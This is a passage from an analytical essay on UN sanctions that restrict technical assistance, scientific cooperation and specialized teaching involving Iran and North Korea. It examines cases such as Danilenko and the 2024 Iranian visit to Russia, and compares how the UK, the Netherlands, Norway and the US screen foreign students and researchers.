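Paragraph 9 allows prohibited items or assistance when the committee finds, in advance and case by case, that they would "clearly not contribute" to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or delivery systems. It mentions food, agricultural, medical and other humanitarian purposes, but these do not exempt anything by themselves. A hospital engineer who wants to train Iranian colleagues on equipment that contains a prohibited component still needs the committee's approval.

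The approval process works better for goods than for knowledge. A government has to send the committee the contract, with end-user guarantees, and a formal Iranian commitment not to divert the items or assistance. If the members agree to decide in writing, they normally have five working days to object, and silence counts as consent. An inspector can later check that a pump supplied to a hospital is still there, but there is no comparable way to check how a technician uses his training.

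### Vyacheslav Danilenko

Danilenko's work in Iran is the best-known example of the kind of help this ban is meant to stop, though all of it came before the ban. *Iran's Work and Foreign Assistance on a Multipoint Initiation System* (Albright, Brannan and colleagues, 2011) traces his career. He worked for three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear weapons center, where he became an expert in how explosions compress materials. He later moved to Ukraine and founded a company that used explosives to make nanodiamonds. The company ran into financial trouble, and in mid-1995 he offered his skills to the Iranian embassy.

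Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, who signed a contract with Danilenko, ran the Physics Research Center, which was then in charge of Iran's secret nuclear work. Albright has argued that such an official had no good reason to care about industrial diamonds. This is a fair point about Iran's aims, but it does not establish what help Danilenko provided.

Danilenko told RFE/RL that the Iranians had asked him for lectures on making diamonds by detonation and that he did nothing else there for six years. If he had known any state secrets, he added, Iran would not have let him leave so freely. According to Albright and colleagues, however, he told the IAEA that he had built a cylinder for firing explosives, though not for spherical systems, and that he did not rule out that his information had been used for other purposes.

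Porter (2011), in *IAEA's "Soviet Nuclear Scientist" Never Worked on Weapons*, defended Danilenko as a specialist who had worked only on nanodiamonds. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, replied that open sources show that he developed inward-converging explosions, and the instruments to measure them, for Soviet weapons. Gorwitz's argument is stronger, since a specialist can make nanodiamonds and also know how to compress a bomb core.

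The IAEA became more cautious about whether a foreign expert had assisted Iran. In 2011 it had "strong indications" that he had (see the first section), but the IAEA (2015) wrote only that earlier information indicated Iran "could have benefitted" from him. Iran confirmed that he was in the country from 1996 to 2001 but said he worked on nanodiamonds. It denied any work on explosive systems in the hemispherical shape that a bomb would need.

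According to a member state, Iran set off a hemispherical explosive charge in 2003, after he had left, and recorded the result with optical fibers and a high-speed camera. Even this experiment, the one that worries inspectors most, took place three years before the first UN sanctions on Iran.

If he had done the same work in 2007, the first question would have been whether a multipoint initiation system, the device he is suspected of helping with, was a prohibited item. Such systems are on the nuclear dual-use list, but paragraph 4(a) then prohibited items on that list only if they would contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work, and an initiation system does not. So a state would have had to rely on paragraph 4(c) and the IAEA's concern about high explosives.

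The act would have been easy to prove, because he admits to lecturing and to building the cylinder, and instruction and training both count as technical assistance. Ukraine would probably have had the clearest duty to stop him, since RFE/RL reported that he held a Ukrainian passport.

The link would have been the weak point of a case against Danilenko, because much of the evidence consists of matches with his publications. The IAEA found details of the 2003 experiment technically consistent with them, and Albright told RFE/RL that Danilenko had co-authored a paper on the same measuring instrument more than a decade earlier. These matches are strong evidence of where Iran got its ideas, but they don't easily establish a breach, because published technology is exempt and Iranian engineers could have read the papers without him. A prosecutor would need proof that he had told them something the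 papers left out.

### The 2024 visit to Russia

The second case involves a government that might have had to judge its own conduct. In the Financial Times investigation *The Covert Trip by Iranian Nuclear Experts to Russia*, Johnson and Seddon (2025) described an August 2024 visit by five Iranians to Russian companies whose products have uses in nuclear weapons testing. Ali Kalvand, a nuclear scientist, led the group, and the other four traveled as employees of his Tehran consulting firm, DamavandTec.

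Johnson and Seddon called this a cover story. The five carried diplomatic service passports, some with consecutive numbers. Western officials told the reporters that one member worked for SPND, an Iranian military research organization that the US government considers the successor to Iran's old weapons program. Another had run a company under US sanctions as a front for SPND's purchasing, and a third was a military counterintelligence officer.

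The New Times' *FT* (2025), a summary of the investigation, adds that Iran's defense ministry had asked Kalvand to arrange the trip and that a Russian scientist, Oleg Maslennikov, had sent an invitation. The companies they visited make klystrons, which amplify microwaves, and electron accelerators, both of which have many civilian uses.

In May 2024 DamavandTec had also written to a Russian supplier about the radioactive isotopes tritium, strontium-90 and nickel-63. Tritium can increase the yield of a nuclear warhead. It is unclear whether the supplier delivered any of them.

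Kalvand said the group represented a private consulting firm, according to Iran International. Neither the Iranian government nor the Kremlin responded to the newspaper's questions, according to The Moscow Times' *Iranian Nuclear Scientists Sought Sensitive Tech During Secret Russia Visit* (2025). Experts thought the group probably could not have toured such sites without approval from the FSB, Russia's security service. Johnson and Seddon cautioned that the trip would not in itself change Western assessments of Iran's nuclear program.

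The restrictions in resolution 1737 had lapsed in January 2016 and did not return until September 2025, so the visit could not have breached them. But until the snapback, resolution 2231 still required Russia to get the Council's approval before supplying Iran with items on the nuclear lists or related technical assistance. Tritium is on the dual-use list, except for small amounts inside devices, so selling it to DamavandTec without approval would probably have been a breach even in 2024.

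In a visit like this one, the restored measures would cover a tritium sale, which resolution 1803 prohibits outright. It is less certain that they would cover the equipment. Some powerful pulsed accelerators are on the dual-use list, but most accelerators are not, and an unlisted model would be covered only if Russia found that it could contribute to a prohibited activity.

The factory tours are the hardest to classify. A trained visitor can learn a good deal by looking, but a tour is not automatically technical assistance. If a Russian engineer explained how to adapt an accelerator for imaging an implosion, that would be technical assistance, and the ban would apply if the accelerator was a prohibited item. Handing out brochures would not be enough. The published accounts do not record what anyone explained during the tours, so they do not show whether the ban applied.

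Paragraph 10 of resolution 1737, which asks states to be vigilant, fits the travel better, but it binds them only to notify the committee when someone on the UN's list enters their territory.

A later exchange comes closer to the core of the ban. *Iranian Nuclear Experts Held Second Covert Meeting With Russian Weapons Institute* (Johnson and Seddon, 2025) describes a visit by another Kalvand delegation in November 2024 to Laser Systems, a St. Petersburg company licensed to develop weapons for Russia's defense ministry. In February 2025, one of the company's researchers traveled to Tehran to meet DamavandTec. Any technical advice he gave there would clearly have been help provided "to Iran", but a regulator would still need to know what they discussed and whether it concerned a prohibited item.

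In practice that regulator would be Russian. Moscow denies that the restored measures exist, and even if it accepted them, the catch-all would let it decide whether its own companies' unlisted products were a problem. Russia had a duty to stop the visit, but a former American official suggested to the Financial Times that it might have allowed a technical exchange as a return favor to Iran, whose partnership with Russia has deepened since the war in Ukraine began.

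## The suspension of scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea

Paragraph 11 of resolution 2321 suspends scientific and technical cooperation with officially sponsored North Koreans until the sanctions committee or a government clears the particular activity. A regulator would therefore have had far less to prove if the five visitors to Russian companies in August 2024 had been North Koreans sent by their government.

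The UN Security Council took almost three months to agree on resolution 2321, longer than it had taken to respond to any previous North Korean nuclear test, according to the record of its *7821st meeting* (2016). The vote was unanimous. The American representative highlighted three advances in the text (cuts to export revenue, limits on North Korean diplomats and tighter control of cargo) but did not mention scientific cooperation.

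### The procedure

The UN Security Council wrote paragraph 11 as one long sentence, but a government can apply it as four questions:

1. Does the scientific or technical cooperation involve "persons or groups officially sponsored by or representing" North Korea? If not, the paragraph does not apply.
2. Is it a medical exchange? If so, the paragraph does not stop it.
3. Is the field nuclear science and technology, aerospace and aeronautical engineering and technology, or advanced manufacturing techniques? If so, the committee must first find that this particular activity will not contribute to North Korea's sensitive nuclear activities or ballistic missile programs.
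4. Is it in any other field? Then the cooperating state makes the same finding itself and notifies the committee in advance.

The third and fourth questions lead to very different amounts of outside control. The committee grants exemptions only by unanimous agreement, as The Sun Malaysia noted in reporting on a recent batch of aid projects, so any of its fifteen members can block a joint aerospace project. In other fields, the state needs no permission and only has to notify the committee. Paragraph 11 sets no minimum notice period or standard of evidence, and the state does not have to give reasons. *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (Security Council Report, 2024) describes the committee as deciding on notifications as well as requests, but under paragraph 11 a government that has notified the committee has complied, even if another member objects to the project.

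The two tracks are easy to mix up. 38 North gives the example of a foreign university considering joint research with North Koreans on nuclear fusion. It advises the university to check what its partners have published. Work on lithium-6, a material used in hydrogen bombs, would be a warning sign, while work only on confining hot plasma with magnets would be less of a concern. Once the project looks free of risk, the foreign partner is to report it to the committee. The screening advice is sensible, but fusion is nuclear science, so notice would not be enough and the committee itself would have to find that the project is free of risk.

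The teaching ban also covers subjects outside the three fields reserved for the committee, including advanced physics, materials science and chemical engineering. A government may therefore decide for itself to approve a joint paper on advanced ceramics with a North Korean state laboratory, but it must prevent a North Korean from taking a specialized course in the same subject. If the joint project includes training, the teaching ban applies to that part.

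Like the teaching ban, the test leaves out chemical and biological weapons. A government assessing a joint study of plant pathogens has to consider only nuclear activities and missiles. If the study counts as a medical exchange, the government does not have to make that assessment, though the technical-assistance ban might still cover the work.

### Who has to prove what

Under the other two bans, courses in unlisted subjects and advice from engineers normally continue unless an official finds a link to a weapons program or a prohibited item.

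Paragraph 11 reverses this by requiring any project that no official has examined to stay suspended. A government that knowingly lets such a project continue is in breach, even if the work is harmless.

The finding is also hard to make, because the official must conclude that the project "will not contribute" to a weapons program, and most scientific methods have many uses. The statistical methods an agronomist uses to fit a curve to harvest data would also work on missile test data. On a very strict reading, no official could clear a project that taught a North Korean partner anything general. The words "particular activity" point to a more workable reading, in which the official considers what the project itself will do, not what someone might one day do with its methods.

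### What the paragraph leaves open

The Council did not define "cooperation". The teaching ban covers private lecturers because it includes the phrase "within their territories or by their nationals". The paragraph on cooperation omits that phrase and refers to "the State engaging in scientific or technical cooperation". A lawyer could therefore argue that the cooperation paragraph covers only government-run programs, such as an exchange agreement between two national academies, and not a professor who writes to a colleague in Pyongyang on her own initiative.

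38 North reads the paragraph broadly and counts joint papers as cooperation. This is probably the better reading, because the paragraph covers cooperation "involving persons" and scholars arrange much of their joint research themselves, so the narrow reading would leave a large gap. Still, a government that prefers the narrow reading can cite some of the paragraph's wording.

On the broader reading, co-authorship fairly clearly counts as cooperation, since two people who plan a study, share data and sign the result have worked together. The word "involving" is wide enough to cover a paper with twenty authors, only one of them a sponsored North Korean, even if most of the others never dealt with him. Conferences are harder to classify. Organizing a workshop with a North Korean delegation is cooperation in the ordinary sense, while merely attending the same conference is not. Inviting a North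 Korean speaker and paying for the flight falls somewhere in between.

The phrase "officially sponsored" is the hardest to interpret. The North Korean state runs the country's universities, so a professor at Kim Il Sung University works for the government and would normally need its permission to travel. By that standard, nearly every working scientist in the country is officially sponsored. But the Council used the broader phrase "DPRK nationals" in the teaching ban, which suggests that it meant to leave some North Koreans out of this suspension, presumably including a chemist who has lived in Japan for decades and has no tie to Pyongyang.

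38 North accepts that some North Korean scholars may not represent their government, but it doubts that any of them is wholly free of its influence. It cites the UN panel of experts, which reported that the government orders scholars and students abroad to send reports home. It also found that several North Korean scholars shared an email address with an information technology agency in North Korea, whose fax number matched those of sanctioned companies. This evidence shows that knowledge could easily reach the state, but not that the state sponsored each scholar's project, and sponsorship is the paragraph's criterion. A cautious university would treat any scholar employed in North Korea as sponsored.

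National law does not necessarily clarify these terms. The European Union copied paragraph 11 almost word for word into its own North Korea sanctions, under the heading *Other Restrictive Measures*, without explaining either term there. Even UN bodies have been unsure what the sanctions allow. In 2016, several asked the committee whether their work with North Korea, including proposed technical assistance, was compatible with the sanctions, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2016). The committee answered positively, but when several asked again in 2018, it replied to only some of the requests.

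### Yugoslavia and Iran

The wording of paragraph 11 appears to come from the Yugoslav sanctions of May 1992. In paragraph 8(c) of *Resolution 757 (1992)*, the UN Security Council told states to halt joint scientific and technical work and cultural contacts with Yugoslavia if they involved "persons or groups officially sponsored by or representing" that country. The core of the sentence is the same as in 2016, except for the cultural part and the name of the country.

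A neighboring clause supports the link. In paragraph 8(a) of the 1992 text, the Council ordered states to reduce the staff at Yugoslav embassies and consulates, and in resolution 2321 it called upon them to do the same at North Korean ones. The evidence for borrowing is the similar wording, not any statement by the drafters, but a phrase this long and unusual is unlikely to recur by coincidence.

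In 1992 the Council had a different aim, which was to isolate Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia rather than to keep weapons knowledge from it. The same resolution cut off trade and most flights, and barred Yugoslav teams from sporting events abroad. Thirteen members voted for it, while China and Zimbabwe abstained. Beta Briefing's *Thirtieth Anniversary of Sanctions on FR Yugoslavia* (2022) described it as severing all scientific, cultural and sports ties, which is broader than the text, because paragraph 8(c) applied only to people with official backing. A Yugoslav academic could visit a foreign colleague without representing Belgrade, so this limit exempted far more people there than it does in North Korea.

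The 1992 clause had no exception for medical exchanges and no way to get a project approved. The Council added both, which turned a tool of diplomatic isolation into a weapons control. But it still suspended cooperation by default, so paragraph 11 covers research that has nothing to do with weapons.

The Council took a different approach to Iran. Paragraph 16 of resolution 1737 limits only the technical cooperation that the IAEA provides or oversees. The agency may help Iran only with food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian needs, and with certain light-water reactor projects, as long as the help does not relate to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water. An IAEA project to breed hardier wheat in Iran is therefore permitted without anyone having to certify that it is harmless. The Council never suspended scientific cooperation with Iran in general, so a French university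 can publish wheat research with an Iranian state institute without notifying the UN.

### A joint paper on crop yields

Suppose an agronomist in Milan and a researcher at a state agricultural academy in Pyongyang want to write a paper on how rainfall affects rice yields. The North Korean works for a state body on a state project, so official sponsorship is hard to deny. The paper does not count as a medical exchange just because it might help people eat better. Its field, agricultural statistics, is not reserved for the committee, so Italy decides whether to allow the cooperation.

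An Italian official would need to know what data and software the two sides will share and what else the North Korean authors have worked on. If the paper uses published rainfall records and standard statistics, and the North Korean authors have only studied rice, the official can reasonably find that the work will not contribute to a nuclear or missile program. Italy then has to notify the committee before the cooperation begins, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

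The resolution does not say how the Italian government is supposed to learn of the paper. Unless Italy has told its universities to report such plans, the agronomist may start work without a finding from the government, even though the project would have passed.

A small change in the research plan would send it to the committee. If the partners design a drone together to measure yields from the air, they are doing aeronautical engineering. Italy could not approve this work itself, even if it were entirely convinced that the drone was only for measuring rice yields. The committee would have to make the finding, with every member agreeing, and paragraph 11 sets no deadline. If the partners only download commercially available satellite images, the work is probably still agricultural statistics, though a cautious official might ask the committee anyway.

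Neither track covers equipment. Resolution 2397 bans the supply of machinery under two broad customs codes that include computers, so the agronomist would need a separate exemption to send her co-author a computer. An equipment exemption can need the approval of the committee's fifteen member governments, whereas a paper about the harvest needs a finding by only one government. Farm projects have also had to get exemptions. *UN authorises N Korea sanctions exemptions for food aid* (O'Kane, 2019) reported in August 2019 that the committee had let an Italian company export agricultural machinery to North Korea and a German charity deliver equipment for producing and storing seed. Both exemptions were due to expire on 25 January 2020.

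### How often governments have used it

There are few published figures on paragraph 11. The committee's report for 2016 lists the paragraph among the available exemptions, but the suspension was then only a month old, and all three approvals recorded that year concerned banking.

The report for 2018 covers a full year. According to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018), the committee approved 17 exemptions:

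| Type of exemption approved in 2018 | Number |
|---|---|
| Humanitarian and other case-by-case exemptions under resolution 2397 | 15 |
| Bank accounts | 1 |
| Joint ventures | 1 |
| Scientific and technical cooperation under paragraph 11 | 0 |

The report does not give the number of requests the committee refused or mention any notifications from states that had cleared projects themselves. The zero could therefore mean that the committee turned projects down, that nobody asked, that governments handled every project on the second track, or that scientists went ahead without telling anyone. NK News reported that the committee approved 38 exemptions for aid in 2019, up from 15 the year before, but those exemptions do not cover research. These figures do not provide a total for either requests or notifications since 2017.

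Other signs also suggest that paragraph 11 has received little attention. In both the 2016 and 2018 reports, the committee's summary of the sanctions mentions the ban on specialized teaching but not the suspension of scientific cooperation, which appears only in the list of exemptions. The 2018 report also counts 102 national reports on the implementation of resolution 2321, so at most a little over half of the UN's 193 members had reported.

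### Civilian science and health

Paragraph 11 is open to the obvious objection that it allows harmless research only as an exception. A government gains little from having an official review a paper on rice, and may fear embarrassment if a co-author turns out to have military ties, so it is easier to refuse or never reply. A university that expects this will not ask. North Korean agronomists and water engineers then lose contact with their foreign colleagues, and ordinary people suffer some of the harm. That is hard to reconcile with the preamble of resolution 2321, where the Council stated that it did not intend the measures to harm civilians. Japan's representative also told the Council that the sanctions were not meant to target ordinary North Koreans.

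Defenders can answer that the Council provided for such work. Medical exchanges need no approval under paragraph 11, and most civilian research needs only a government's own finding and a letter to the committee. The committee also has a general power to grant exemptions under paragraph 25 of resolution 2397. In its guidance on that paragraph, the United Nations (2023) noted that the Council has repeatedly said the sanctions are not meant to restrict cooperation and aid that they do not prohibit. That assurance is little help with a joint paper, because paragraph 11 prohibits it until a government or the committee clears it.

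The exception for "medical exchanges" plainly covers a visit by surgeons, but less clearly covers a joint laboratory study of tuberculosis, and it does not lift the bans on equipment. The Council created a standing humanitarian exception in resolution 2664 in 2022, but according to a committee note published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it applies only to the asset freeze. Activities barred by other measures, including those in resolution 2321, still need case-by-case exemptions. The templates on the United Nations' *Humanitarian Exemption Requests* page call for a project outline and a detailed list of items, which suits a shipment of medical supplies better than a research project.

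Exemptions can also take months. In February 2026 the committee cleared 17 humanitarian projects, according to ot.gr's *UN Panel Approves Sanctions Exemptions for North Korea Aid* (2026). The Sun Malaysia reported that the projects, some of them UNICEF's, had been waiting since the first half of 2025, or at least seven months. A joint drone project for measuring rice fields is unlikely to be cleared faster than aid for children.

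The delay is a good argument against requiring the committee's approval, but a weaker one against the rule as a whole, because a willing government can clear most civilian research in a day. Researchers can get that clearance only if their government has an office that will consider the request.

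## How governments applied the teaching ban to students and researchers

The teaching ban, too, depends on national offices to turn "specialized teaching" into a form students can fill in or a rule admissions officers can follow.

For European Union members, EU law has turned the UN's request into a duty. Soon after resolution 1737, EU ministers agreed to take measures to keep Iranian nationals from studying proliferation-sensitive subjects in the EU, according to the European Commission (2007). The Iranian teaching ban is now in Article 21 of a 2010 EU decision, which the Dutch government interprets as binding.

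For North Korea, Article 30 of another EU decision requires member states to "exercise vigilance and prevent" the teaching, and it names all eleven disciplines that the Council listed in 2016. But it keeps older wording in two places, covering disciplines that "would contribute" to nuclear activities "and" delivery systems, whereas the UN text has used "could" and "or" since resolution 2270. As worded, the EU version is slightly narrower than the obligation it is meant to implement. The UN text still binds EU members, so the difference would matter mainly to someone challenging a refusal in court.

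Neither EU text mentions forms, deadlines or appeals. Governments worked these out for themselves, in very different ways.

| Country | Who needs clearance | Who decides | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Postgraduates and researchers in listed subjects, except some nationalities | Foreign Office | 19,300 applications in 2017 |
| Netherlands, 2008–2013 | Iranian nationals, for parts of some master's courses and (at first) five nuclear sites | Education minister | 13 requests by May 2013, of which 7 refused |
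| Netherlands, from 2019 | Anyone in listed missile-related fields | Officials advise and the university acts | More than 750 people screened by July 2021, about ten flagged |
| Norway | Iranians applying for residence permits, case by case | Immigration agency, on the security service's advice | About 70 Iranians deported or stripped of visas by the time of the nuclear deal |
| United States | Iranians with certain career plans, and foreigners who would receive controlled technology | State and Commerce Departments | None in its 2017 report to the UN on the teaching ban |

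### The United Kingdom: screening by subject

Britain introduced the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) for postgraduate students in 2007 and extended it to researchers in 2021. Applicants in a listed subject need a certificate before they can get a visa. A unit in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) considers the applications for what the FCDO (2020) called counter-proliferation purposes.

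The scheme covers much more than the UN ban. According to the University of Bath's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) for Academics/Researchers*, it applies where knowledge could be used in advanced conventional military technology, weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery. Loughborough University's *Advanced Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) for Researchers* lists pharmacology and biology among the subjects. The University of Oxford's *The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* adds some courses in mathematics and medicine, and four-year undergraduate master's degrees in physics and materials. A doctorate on plant pathogens falls outside both UN teaching bans but could well need an ATAS certificate in Britain.

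Nationality still matters, because students from some countries are exempt and can join the same laboratory, on the same project, without any check.

University staff must check that each student who needs a certificate has one, as the University of Bath's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) procedure* (2026) specifies, but they do not judge the risk. The University of St Andrews makes no formal offer until the Foreign Office has cleared the applicant. The applicant cannot apply for a visa without that offer, so a delay in clearance delays both the offer and the visa application.

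Delays are the scheme's best-documented failure. Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026) records a January 2026 debate in which Wendy Chamberlain, the member of parliament for St Andrews, said the minister had confirmed a standard time of 30 working days. She knew of applicants who had waited up to six months. About a quarter of the university's skilled worker visa applications in the previous year involved ATAS checks, which also affected the start dates of a tenth of its ATAS students.

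A late start can set a researcher back by more than a few weeks, since research grants often have fixed dates. The Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities, had told Chamberlain that some applicants had gone to other countries and that large companies had pulled out of university projects. The group had earlier warned of "severe delays" in medicine, engineering and computer science, according to Research Professional News' *Russell Group says Academic Technology Approval Scheme backlog risks putting researchers off*.

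Applicants also struggle to find out the status of their applications. One St Andrews academic was waiting for a routine renewal when his father died in Syria. Officials told him that if he left Britain he would have to restart both his visa and ATAS applications. Chamberlain's staff wrote to the scheme's only email address and then rang the Foreign Office helpline, where the person who answered did not know what ATAS was. The academic missed the funeral. Chamberlain acknowledged that the academic's check finished within the standard six weeks, so the problem was poor communication rather than delay.

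The Foreign and Commonwealth Office, as it was then called, received 19,300 applications in 2017, according to its reply to an information request. The scheme was extended to researchers four years later, so the number has probably grown. The figure covers only applications, so it does not show how selective the screening is or how many refused applicants had any link to Iran or North Korea.

### The Netherlands: the nationality rule

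The Dutch government first applied the ban by nationality, barring Iranians from certain master's-level teaching from 2008 unless the education minister granted an exemption. It also barred them from five nuclear sites. Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website, lists these as the research reactors at Delft and Petten, the Borssele power station, the enrichment company Urenco and the waste store COVRA.

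In 2008 a minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the rule excluded Iranians only from particular course components, places and data files, not from whole degrees. Nobody had yet asked for an exemption. Some institutions went further. The University of Twente for a time refused all students from Iran, arguing that it could not keep them out of open lectures, according to DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012).

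Three Dutch nationals of Iranian origin (an undergraduate, a doctoral student and a professor) and a campaign group sued the Dutch state. On 3 February 2010 the district court in The Hague ruled in their favour, finding that the regulation breached Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids discrimination. DutchNews' *Iranian students face discrimination* (2010) cited a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS that no other country had such a ban.

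The Dutch foreign minister defended the government's distinction by nationality in a letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011), arguing that it followed directly from resolution 1737 because paragraph 17 refers to "Iranian nationals". The minister also wrote that the resolution obliges states to prevent such teaching, although the text only "calls upon" them to do so.

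The appeal court rejected this argument in April 2011. According to *Gerechtshof*, the claimants' press release, the court thought the UN resolution had never called for excluding one population group. It also thought the exclusion stigmatized the claimants, hurt their chances of academic work and was ineffective. In its view, a state that wanted to protect secrets better should take extra precautions against everyone.

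The minister's reply was to apply the ruling to the claimants alone. Other Iranian students still needed exemptions while the state appealed.

On 14 December 2012 the Supreme Court also ruled against the state. It found that the regulation conflicted with the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights, according to Univers, a Dutch university magazine. The state had claimed it could not comply with the UN sanctions without singling out Iranians. The court called this unconvincing because, as DutchNews reported, other countries had managed it.

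The judges were right that the nationality test was unnecessary. A rule that closes a reactor course to anyone without clearance also closes it to Iranians without clearance, so the government could pursue the Council's aim without such a test. The state was right about the Council's wording, but it could not show that its own regulation had to copy it.

The harder legal issue was Article 103 of the UN Charter, which puts Charter obligations above other treaties. The Supreme Court held that Dutch judges could fully review whether national measures comply with fundamental rights, even when those measures implement Security Council obligations. Busstra, who worked at the Dutch foreign ministry, accepted that this matched earlier rulings by the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. But she criticized the Supreme Court for following them too easily, without reasoning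 of its own, in a country whose constitutional tradition gives international law unusual weight.

The victory changed less than the claimants had hoped. In February 2013 Iranian students still faced extra paperwork for nine master's degrees, according to DutchNews' *The Netherlands continues to discriminate against Iranian students* (2013). That May the education minister said in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jasper van Dijk (SP) en Van Meenen (D66)* (2013) that thirteen students had asked for exemptions since the rule began. Four did not need one, two got one and seven did not. The minister saw no reason to apologize and ruled out compensation.

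Those figures miss people like Nasser Kalantar, the professor among the claimants, whom the ban could restrict without a formal refusal. He had worked as a nuclear physicist at the University of Groningen since 1993 and held both passports. Under the site ban, he and some of his doctoral students were no longer welcome at meetings at nuclear facilities such as Petten, according to UKrant's *Kalantar is waiting for the apology*.

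### The Netherlands: screening everyone

In November 2013 the Dutch government replaced the ban with a requirement that people of every nationality, including the Dutch, obtain an exemption. The *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013), published in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, listed six areas, all at Delft University of Technology. They included reactor physics, hypersonic aerodynamics, re-entry technology and a student rocket project. Bachelor's courses were exempt. The minister had to grant an exemption unless there was an unacceptably high risk that the knowledge would help Iran's program.

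This change meant that Iranians no longer needed special permission merely because of their nationality. It also extended the prohibition to anyone offering specialized knowledge, so both universities and companies training engineers could break the law.

The Iranian teaching ban lapsed with the nuclear deal, but the Dutch government soon found another legal basis for screening. In April 2019, worried about Iranian missiles, it set up a task force to check students and researchers against the EU's ban on missile-related technology and technical assistance. That August the European Commission gave a formal opinion that some higher education and applied research can count as technical assistance, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 2 juni 2023* (2023). The technical-assistance ban could therefore cover some of what the teaching ban had covered.

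An applicant fills in a questionnaire and sends evidence to a "knowledge embargo desk" at the education ministry. If the desk sees a possible risk, the task force investigates further. Until 2026, the check for Iran ended in advice to the university, which had to decide what to do.

By July 2021 officials had screened more than 750 people at five universities and one college of applied sciences. About ten posed a possible risk because of their knowledge and networks, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2021). Ministers said in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021) that most of these people were already in the Netherlands. Universities could keep critical knowledge from them, examine their research proposals more closely or end risky partnerships. In extreme cases a university could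 change or end someone's studies.

An outside evaluation concluded that the process worked well and had reduced security risks, but that officials were not screening some groups. In their response, ministers mentioned visiting scientists and researchers attached to other groups, who also needed clearance if they joined work in a listed field. The task force had no power to establish that anyone had broken the rules or to judge whether a university's response was good enough.

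Screening by advice also gave students less legal recourse. Students refused an exemption under the North Korea rules could object to the government within six weeks, but those who received a negative risk assessment under the Iran rules could not, because Dutch administrative law does not treat advice as a decision. They could only contest whatever the university did next, even though the university had not made the assessment. The government promised to examine whether students had enough ways to defend themselves.

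### Norway: permits and a prosecution

Norway applied the ban mostly through residence permits. The government told universities to assess foreign applicants themselves before the applicants sought a permit, and wrote that the sanctions rules gave universities both a right and a duty to refuse some Iranian and North Korean students. In practice, the police security service (PST) often advised the immigration agency to reject people whom a university had already accepted.

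Around 70 Iranians had been deported or had lost their visas by the time of the nuclear deal, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Hopes rise for Iranian students*. Universitetsavisa's *Iranians protest against discrimination* reported that at least ten students and doctoral candidates had arrived at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim on visas that let them start work early, but the agency rejected their permits months later.

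Three institutes at NTNU appealed on behalf of four doctoral candidates, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *NTNU appeals rejection of Iranian students*. The same site's *Brief reprieve for Iranian students* reported that three of the candidates won a week's delay of their removal while the agency considered the complaint.

Two others, Hamideh Kaffash and Shahin Akbarnejad, sued. Kaffash had moved to Norway for a doctorate in metallurgy and learned eight months later that she could not stay. According to the German broadcaster DW, PST's spokesman, Arne Christian Haugstøyl, argued that some governments send students abroad to gain knowledge for weapons of mass destruction, and said that applications for "problematic studies" had risen sharply. He told a newspaper that Iran's previous government had openly said it would use students to get around technology sanctions, The Local reported.

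Haugstøyl also said that all the applicants seemed to be top students, so one might question whether their papers were genuine. This is a poor test, since doctoral programs select top students. Akbarnejad answered that he, his supervisors and NTNU had all documented that the research was completely open and had nothing to do with weapons. The Oslo District Court nonetheless ruled against both students, and they were awaiting a new trial when Ny Tid, a Norwegian newspaper, wrote about the case.

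Norway was one of the few countries that kept this policy after the UN eased its sanctions in January 2016, according to Universitas' *These are the students PST is afraid of*. Norway later prosecuted a host.

The defendant was a German-Iranian professor at NTNU who had let four Iranian visitors into his laboratory in 2018 and 2019. The charges covered Iran sanctions, export controls and data security. One visitor allegedly installed software that let him keep collecting data without university credentials, according to the Associated Press' *Norway Charges Professor With Violating Sanctions On Iran* (2021). The prosecutor told the broadcaster NRK that he was not claiming the knowledge had helped Iran's nuclear program, but he considered its potential to do so serious, according to Arab News' *Norway charges professor with violating sanctions on Iran*.

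Much of the case concerned a scanning electron microscope. Companies have sold such instruments since the 1960s, but Norway controls them because they can help study materials for nuclear weapons. The Oslo District Court concluded that the visitors could have used it to examine metal alloys with possible military applications, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Norwegian court convicts scientist who let Iranian students use microscope*. In November 2022, the court sentenced the professor to eight months in prison. It would have imposed a longer sentence if the university's routines had not been "deficient", according to Times Higher Education's *Norway jails researcher who let Iranians use microscope* (2022).

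An appeal court later acquitted him completely. *Dual Use, Double Risk*, an article by the Norwegian law firm Brækhus, explains that the court found that the exemptions for basic research and public-domain information covered the use of the microscope. The appeal court considered what the visitors were doing with the microscope, whereas the first court had considered what it could be used for. An instrument that can examine alloys can almost always help a weapons program, so if capability were enough, most materials laboratories would need a license for each foreign guest.

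The acquittal did not save the professor's academic career. NTNU introduced strict new security procedures, and Brækhus describes "hyper-enforcement" by university administrators, with some research centers no longer hiring anyone from Iran, China or Russia. Institutions adopted these nationality bans because they feared prosecution, and no court had reviewed them.

### The United States: visas and exports

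American law combines a visa rule for Iranians with export rules that cover laboratory work. Section 501 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012 requires the State Department to deny a visa to any Iranian citizen it judges to be seeking university study to prepare for a career in Iran's energy sector, or in nuclear science, nuclear engineering or a related field in Iran.

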